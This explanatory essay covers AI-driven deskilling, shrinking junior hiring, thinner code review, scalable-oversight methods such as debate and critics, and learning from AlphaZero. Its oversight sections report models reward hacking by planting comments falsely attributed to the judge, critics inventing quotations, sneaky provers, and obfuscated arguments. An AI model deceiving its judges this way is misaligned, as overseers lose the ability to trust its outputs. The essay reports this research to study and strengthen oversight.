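The results with AI switched on also suggest that something besides skill had changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% they found without it in the first. Randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. If the patients were similar and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, AI should have kept the rate at or above its old level. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because regular use of AI had already made doctors worse at the examinations without it.

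Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. A lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though it would harm patients just as much in the meantime.

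A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them in examinations without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either, and one centre may not be typical. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but far from established.

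### Newcomers who never learn

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they used AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill when AI can do the work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

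Half the programmers had access to a chatbot that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and the ideas behind Trio.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although it is about 15% of the total. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all of its members finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. People without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

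The quiz scores also varied widely with how people used the chatbot. The table covers 24 of the 26 people who had it.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
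| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the chatbot, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

The experiment doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", because the AI group was no slower and the quiz tested only one package, straight after the work. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questioned that conclusion, which some readers had drawn. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so the result doesn't apply only to beginners. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' experience of coding.

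Shen and Tamkin also struggled to get people to work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite a stricter warning. Employers who want beginners to practise unaided may have the same problem.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT reported something similar about writing in 2025. They asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and measured electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT users were less mentally engaged, felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble quoting from what they had just written. But the work was a preprint, and only 18 people took part in the final session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it. Lower brain activity during a task is also weak evidence of lasting harm, since a person using a calculator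 thinks less about long division but doesn't necessarily forget how to do it.

AI can help people learn if it makes them do the thinking. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Both chatbots greatly improved the students' practice scores. But in a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had received hints did about as well as the group without AI. Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class with active exercises, and in less time.

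Those students were there to learn, while an employer usually pays for finished work. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had the AI, which the researchers compared to an "exoskeleton". A manager who saw only the finished work might never have noticed that the consultants couldn't do it without the AI.

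### Fewer beginners

Most experts also need a junior job to learn in. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

The gap has other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes affected young programmers and came at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford researchers' 2025 analysis gave some reason to think AI was also involved, because the gap remained when they left out technology companies and when they compared workers within the same company. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found in 2025 that companies adopting AI reduced their junior staff mainly by hiring fewer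 people, not by dismissing them. That fits a shrinking supply of beginners, although companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, spread evenly over 30-year careers. About 33 retire each year, so it needs about 33 beginners a year to stay the same size. If only half as many enter, the profession shrinks by about 17 people a year.

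| Years after entry halves | All experts | Experts with at least ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 10 | 833 | 667 |
| 20 | 667 | 500 |
| 30 | 500 | 333 |

The number of senior experts doesn't fall for ten years, because everyone who will become senior in that time has already started work. If employers then restored entry to 33 a year, the number would still fall to 500 by year 20 and wouldn't return to 667 until year 40. In practice, a shortage might raise pay and attract more entrants sooner. The profession might also need fewer people if AI let each expert check more work.

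The loss might not show up at all in the total number of experts. Suppose employers keep hiring 33 people a year, but half of them learn to do the job only with AI. After 30 years there would still be 1,000 qualified people, but only 500 could check the AI's work unaided.

Existing experts could lose skill much sooner. In the Polish study, unaided detection fell by about a fifth in relative terms within months. If AI caused a similar drop across a whole profession, it would be larger than the 17% loss of experts that would result from halving the number of new entrants for ten years. Neither employment figures nor exams taken with AI would reveal the drop.

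### Code that people stop reading

AI companies are an early example of organisations that produce more than their staff can read. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. OpenAI and Google have reported similar figures, but none of these figures measures whether anyone checked the code.

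Staff comments, including those from the two OpenAI researchers mentioned earlier, suggest that many people no longer read it closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He says people at the company now step in only when something seems wrong, and that it is moving towards a stage where AI starts most of the agents and hundreds or thousands run at once. This is the monitoring job Bainbridge described, but with many more machines to watch.

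Outsiders can't measure code review inside these companies, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer there proposes a change, and a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the project. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the last quarter of that period, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI, and the true share was probably higher because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

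People still reviewed most changes. They reviewed about 78% in early 2024, and in June 2026 they reviewed 79% of those without detected AI use and 71% of those with it. But the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines fell from about 4 to 1.8 for changes without detected AI use, and was 1.4 for those with it.

Much of this fall came from changes getting longer. The paper's figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with AI use also received about 1.1 comments each, but averaged about 770 lines.

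Among 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In projects active throughout the study, the share in June 2026 was 44%, so much of the fall came from the accounts working on different projects.

Comment counts are a rough measure of how much attention reviewers pay to code, and a worse measure of whether they understand it. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to read. Comments could also become rarer because the code was better or because an AI reviewer had already caught the faults. A reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to say, or comment on its style without understanding what it does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can't show whether people understand the code, so they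 propose asking developers to explain it.

Reviewing less code may weaken programmers' ability to review it. Reading a colleague's code is one of the main ways programmers learn how a system works, and beginners who receive fewer comments have fewer of their mistakes explained. An organisation that saves time on review this year could therefore have fewer people able to review code later.

### Whether skills move up a level

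One reply is that people have lost skills to machines before and moved on to harder work. Early programmers wrote instructions for a computer's processor by hand. Compilers made this unnecessary by translating more readable programming languages into those instructions. Few programmers today could check a compiler's output, but programmers now write far larger programs.

Programmers can predict what their code will do without reading the compiler's output because compilers rarely make mistakes and programming languages have precise rules. Millions of people also use the same few compilers, so someone is likely to find any fault and specialists are likely to fix it for everyone. But a request to an AI system in ordinary English leaves many details open, and the same request can produce a different program each time. A fault in one of those programs may exist nowhere else, in which case no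 other user will find it.

The reply is much stronger for formal proofs. Mathematicians can stop checking individual steps because Lean does it reliably, and spend their time on definitions and ideas. The reply could also apply to colonoscopy if AI found growths reliably and was always available. Doctors would then lose little by getting worse at finding growths unaided, until the system failed or was used on a kind of patient it handled badly.

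People must also be able to learn the harder skill without the easier one. Calculators are a fairly encouraging case. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. But heavy calculator use seemed to hold back American fourth graders, who are still learning basic arithmetic.

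In programming, moving up a level would mean writing less code and spending more time judging it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact commands will matter less as AI improves. They instead tested the skills a person needs to supervise AI, and the programmers who had let AI write all the code scored only 39%.

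## Using AI systems to help people judge AI output

Programmers who can't find the errors in AI-written code might still judge it well if another AI system pointed them to the line with the error. Most methods of scalable oversight depend on this kind of help. AI does most of the checking and leaves the person a smaller question they can still answer.

Researchers usually test these methods by having a weaker judge, either a non-specialist or a small AI model, evaluate a stronger model's answers to questions with known solutions. They can then count the judge's mistakes, but the evidence comes only from questions that someone can already answer.

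### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest method adds one AI system, called a critic, which receives the task and the proposed answer and lists any flaws it finds. The person reads the answer and the critic's objections, checks each objection, and decides whether to accept the answer.

OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and in 2024 they found the same for code. The critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist, so people had to check them too. The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

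In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used five pairs of AI models to study when a critic helps a weaker judge. The stronger model in each pair solved programming or visual logic problems, and the weaker one judged whether the solutions were right. In one version, the judge heard only the stronger model defending its solution. In the other, the stronger model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

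The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so one good critique may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that improved were also the most capable.

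When an AI critic finds nothing wrong with an answer, the answer may be right or the critic may have missed an error. To judge how far to trust that result, people would need to know how often the critic catches errors planted as a test.

People may also trust an answer more after checking it badly. In the experiments reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Neither of the two simple checking procedures in the study had an overall advantage. The researchers recommend comparing any such procedure with accepting everything the AI says. If a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, someone who always agrees with it will be right 95% of the time. Someone who sometimes overrules it will do better only if they are right in more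 than half of the cases where they overrule it.

### Debate

In the form of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend different answers to the same question, and training rewards the system whose answer the human judge picks. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In their first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a judge that saw only those pixels. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

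Debate can also save a person from reading a long document. Suppose a judge has to decide what a 600-page report on a factory fire says about the sprinklers. One debater falsely claims that the report found them working where the fire started, and quotes page 212, which says the system passed an inspection in March. The other debater replies that the fire was in November, and quotes page 348: "The valve supplying the east wing had been shut since September." The first debater accepts this but says the fire started in the west wing.

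The dispute now depends only on where the fire started. The second debater quotes page 87: "The fire began in the east-wing paint store." The judge turns to that page, finds the line and rejects the first debater's claim. If a later page had corrected page 87, the first debater would have had a strong reason to quote it.

The judge can now be fairly sure that the claim is false, but still knows very little about the fire. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes some researchers' more ambitious hope that every answer people rely on will lead back to something a person fully understood.

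Many early experiments used a similar arrangement, in which the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. For one of them, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges did significantly better with two debaters than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

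Part of that benefit came from the debaters quoting a text the judge could not see. Such quotes are useful, but they don't help a judge who can't understand them. Results were more mixed when judges had all the information, including in the experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who lacked expertise rather than access to a text. The researchers collected 507 judgements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

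| What participants had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two AI debaters, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Two AI debaters, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many false beliefs, but with roughly 100 people in each part of the experiment, the 57.6% result isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Voting seems to help more, although the researchers calculated the votes by regrouping judgements they had already collected. Confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy. In a larger pool of judgements made after debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence.

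*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes a similar study of claims about COVID-19 and climate change, in which some judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical. Debate helped both groups judge the COVID-19 claims, though it helped the sceptics less.

### Splitting a question into parts

The fire debate ended at a single line, but many claims depend on a whole network of smaller ones. Debaters can repeatedly choose one part of the network to argue about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second challenges a step that uses a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which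 version of the library is installed, which a person can look up.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a person has to check. If each claim depends on ten narrower ones, six rounds of splitting produce a million small claims, but a debate that follows one path leaves the person only one to judge. Splitting can also work without an opponent, with AI systems answering the smaller questions, a person checking those answers, and someone combining them. The combined answer can still be wrong if each part is right but the parts don't fit together.

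A more serious problem is that a debater can split a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report finding this in debates between people about physics questions, and they call such arguments "obfuscated arguments". Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the error.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater could claim that RSA-2048 has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to learn something about the unknown factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the quick test is so much easier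 to check. The arguments they found in physics were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

A judge who checked a few random steps of a long argument would probably miss a single false one, just as an inspector who samples a system's answers would probably miss a rare error. Random checks would work much better on an argument that could fail only if many of its steps were false.

One solution is to make the debater write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long for even an AI system to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate, between a prover and an estimator:

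1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the older form of debate, the opponent had to find the false part. The estimator can instead give many of the parts a lower probability, and it wins if the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. So a prover can no longer win just by hiding an error where neither side can find it.

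The disadvantage is that the method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. The conclusion has a probability of about 99% if each claim has a probability of 99.99%, but only about 37% if each has a probability of 99%. A person could hardly tell 99.99% confidence in a claim from 99%, so the method rejects arguments that depend on the difference. The prover needs an argument that small changes in the probabilities can't overturn, such as one supported by several separate tests.

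Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that trained models would behave this way. Three of the authors also found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The method still relies on a person to make the last small judgement. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. If most people share a misconception, a debater could steer the argument towards it.

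### Weak labels and readable solutions

Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers, some of which are wrong, and see whether the model does better than the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if it were trained on correct answers. If it reaches 80% when trained on the supervisor's answers, it has closed half of the 20-point gap.

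In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, a much older system. Their training method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. When it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, it closed much less of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

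This method gives people no new way to check an individual answer. The strong model may learn its supervisor's consistent mistakes, even if it doesn't learn the random ones. In a field where nobody knows the right answers, people could not measure how much of the gap the model had recovered.

Training can also make solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model to solve primary-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. As training went on, its solutions became harder to follow, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

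The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They also trained a larger model to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in its helpful role and for wrong ones in its sneaky role. Each round of training gave the verifier new tricks to learn from. People became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though a small model had done the checking during training. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at judging the sneaky ones.

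The verifier's size affected training. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the solver's, but became unstable at one ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. These results may partly reflect the training settings, but they suggest that a verifier can be too weak or too similar to the system it checks.

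Training a model to write readable solutions made it less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The model trained to be readable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model could check. The solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time, and the translated versions 56.9%. A single model trained to do both jobs was correct only 22.3% of the time.

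Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow. A translation may also justify an answer without describing how the solver reached it. AI developers report that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how the models reach their answers.

### Oversight during training

Debate is meant to improve a model during training as well as to help people judge finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution.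 The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In the ordinary version, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model's reward kept rising even as it gave fewer right answers.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy remained close to its peak. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program that knew the answers set the rewards. Debate raised the best accuracy only slightly, but avoiding the later decline could matter more, because in work without known answers, developers couldn't see the decline and stop training in time.

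The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at great length. The researchers therefore limited it to 150 words or fewer, which also left it less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

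Kenton and colleagues think debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Their experiment covered only maths problems with definite final answers. In work where people disagree about what a good answer is, the judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

A wider gap in ability also makes oversight less reliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) rated AI models on a scale like chess's Elo system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. It considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Across a 400-point gap, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% for finding a flaw hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game.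 The chances fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. These estimates come from trends in four games, so they are a rough guide to real oversight.

### When AI judges share mistakes

Replacing human judges with AI makes oversight much cheaper, but people then need a reason to trust the AI judge. A second AI system could check the first, and a third could check the second. Each new checker helps only if it catches errors that the others miss.

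Suppose one checker misses 10% of errors. If a second also misses 10% and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only 1% of errors get past both. But if the second misses 80% of the errors that the first missed, 8% get past both, so adding it helps very little.

AI models' mistakes are often related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that models are especially likely to make the same errors if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* also finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable. AI checkers could therefore become less independent as people rely more on AI.

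Checking an AI judge with a different type of AI may not catch its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compared language models with AI judges of another type and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of those judges. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the people who set the correct marks.

All five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs also used a critic and a judge from the same model family. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The judge might also find such a critic easier to understand. The researchers said they would test mixed pairs.

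Carro and colleagues' experiments give some support for using a mix of models as judges. Reading a debate didn't reliably help a single AI judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of seven judges, discussing their verdicts raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models. When they were copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%.

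In those uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different persona, so the choice of models may not explain all of the improvement. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

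An independent checker should therefore come from a different developer and have different training data where possible. It should give its verdict before seeing any others, and its reward shouldn't depend on agreeing with them. Developers can test its independence by planting known errors and counting how many both checkers miss, since separate accuracy scores wouldn't show whether they miss the same errors. At some point, checking also has to rest on evidence other than another model's opinion, such as a laboratory test, a proof in Lean, a line in a document or the judgement of a specialist who can still do the work unaided.

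## Turning machine results into human understanding

Specialists who can check AI's work may also be able to learn from it. Chess and Go are good tests of this, because programs have beaten the best players for years, and players who learn from them should choose better moves.

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, according to U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans*. Hall and Vold argue that people should treat such a program as a teacher and study how it won. Go professionals appear to have done this. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more moves with no precedent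 in the records, and these tended to be better than the new moves players had tried before.

Better moves don't prove better understanding, because players can memorise a program's openings. The study also compares different periods, so other changes in how professionals train could explain some of the improvement. In chess, too, today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation, but the best programs often play in ways that people can't fully understand, according to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*. People can therefore learn a lot from machines without catching up with them.

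### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its neural network nevertheless encodes many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

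AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, which it uses to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. A search program then explores possible continuations and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found the weights as follows:

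1. They took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.
2. They compared the continuation that the search preferred with others that it rejected.
3. They looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step. If the plan was to prevent something, its score had to be no higher than theirs.
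4. They chose the weights with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero and removes irrelevant information.

Suppose the network used only three numbers, and the preferred continuation led to (2, 5, 1) while a rejected one led to (2, 3, 4). Weights of (0, 1, 0) would give them scores of 5 and 3, which suggests that the second number reflects whatever made the preferred continuation better. The method works without anyone describing the concept in advance, but it doesn't produce a description.

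Many of these concepts might have been useful in only one position, so the researchers tested whether a weaker network could learn them. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty rounds of training on a small set of examples brought it to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play.

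This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then compared patterns in AlphaZero's games with patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns accounted for it better. That eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original set passed both tests. The grandmasters therefore saw only concepts that a weaker network could learn, and their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

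Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
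| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, provoking Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left Black's king exposed. White could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but would have been losing without the pawn move.

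Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it was so small. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the four participants may have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They also admit their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. The grandmasters could apply what they had learned to new positions, which is part of understanding it, but their comments are weaker evidence that they could explain it.

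### From chess to physics

Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, showed in 2018 that popular methods of interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks worked, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. She later stopped trying to describe a whole network and tried to pass on part of what it had learned. She drew on the "zone of proximal development" from educational theory, meaning what a learner can do with help but not alone.

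The Russian report summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins' book *The Prediction Revolution*, which MIT Technology Review published in November 2026. According to the report, Kim concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with solving problems in a way they couldn't explain to colleagues. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes these doubts to the magazine instead.

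Learning from a machine can be harder in physics than it was for the chess grandmasters, who could practise on many short problems that shared an idea and had known answers. A physicist studying a network's prediction about a new material might have only one example, and checking a guess about it could take a year of experiments. Formal mathematics is more like chess, because a specialist could try to prove altered versions of a theorem and check each attempt with Lean.

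Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He finds this unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Newsroom America reports that he calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" but thinks it can be avoided. He proposes building tools, possibly AI systems, that break such solutions into manageable pieces.

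As with long proofs, this would work best where the parts are fairly independent. Physicists would still have to check that the parts added up to the original solution.

### The unit-distance conjecture

Mathematicians have already worked through one important machine result in this way, OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős used a square grid to arrange *n* points so that as many pairs as possible were one unit apart. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid makes that distance one unit. Erdős chose numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, which made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* was large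 enough.

OpenAI's model showed that, for some fixed ε, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed this limit. Each point in Erdős's grid can stand for a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ever larger number systems, which contain many more elements exactly one unit from zero.

The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the number theory involved. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) then gave a simplified and somewhat more general proof in about four pages. Will Sawin, one of its authors, saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many.

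The paper came out with OpenAI's announcement on 20 May. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this problem on a top-ten list on 16 April and was surprised that AI solved it within about a month. The mathematicians therefore probably took less than five weeks to check and rewrite the proof.

Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything. They learned that advanced number theory has more to offer this kind of geometry than they had suspected, but they gained no powerful new geometric tools. He explained that people had missed the construction because finding it required someone to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think the grid worth generalising, and know the right number theory. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, admitted that he had never thought of trying to disprove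 the conjecture.

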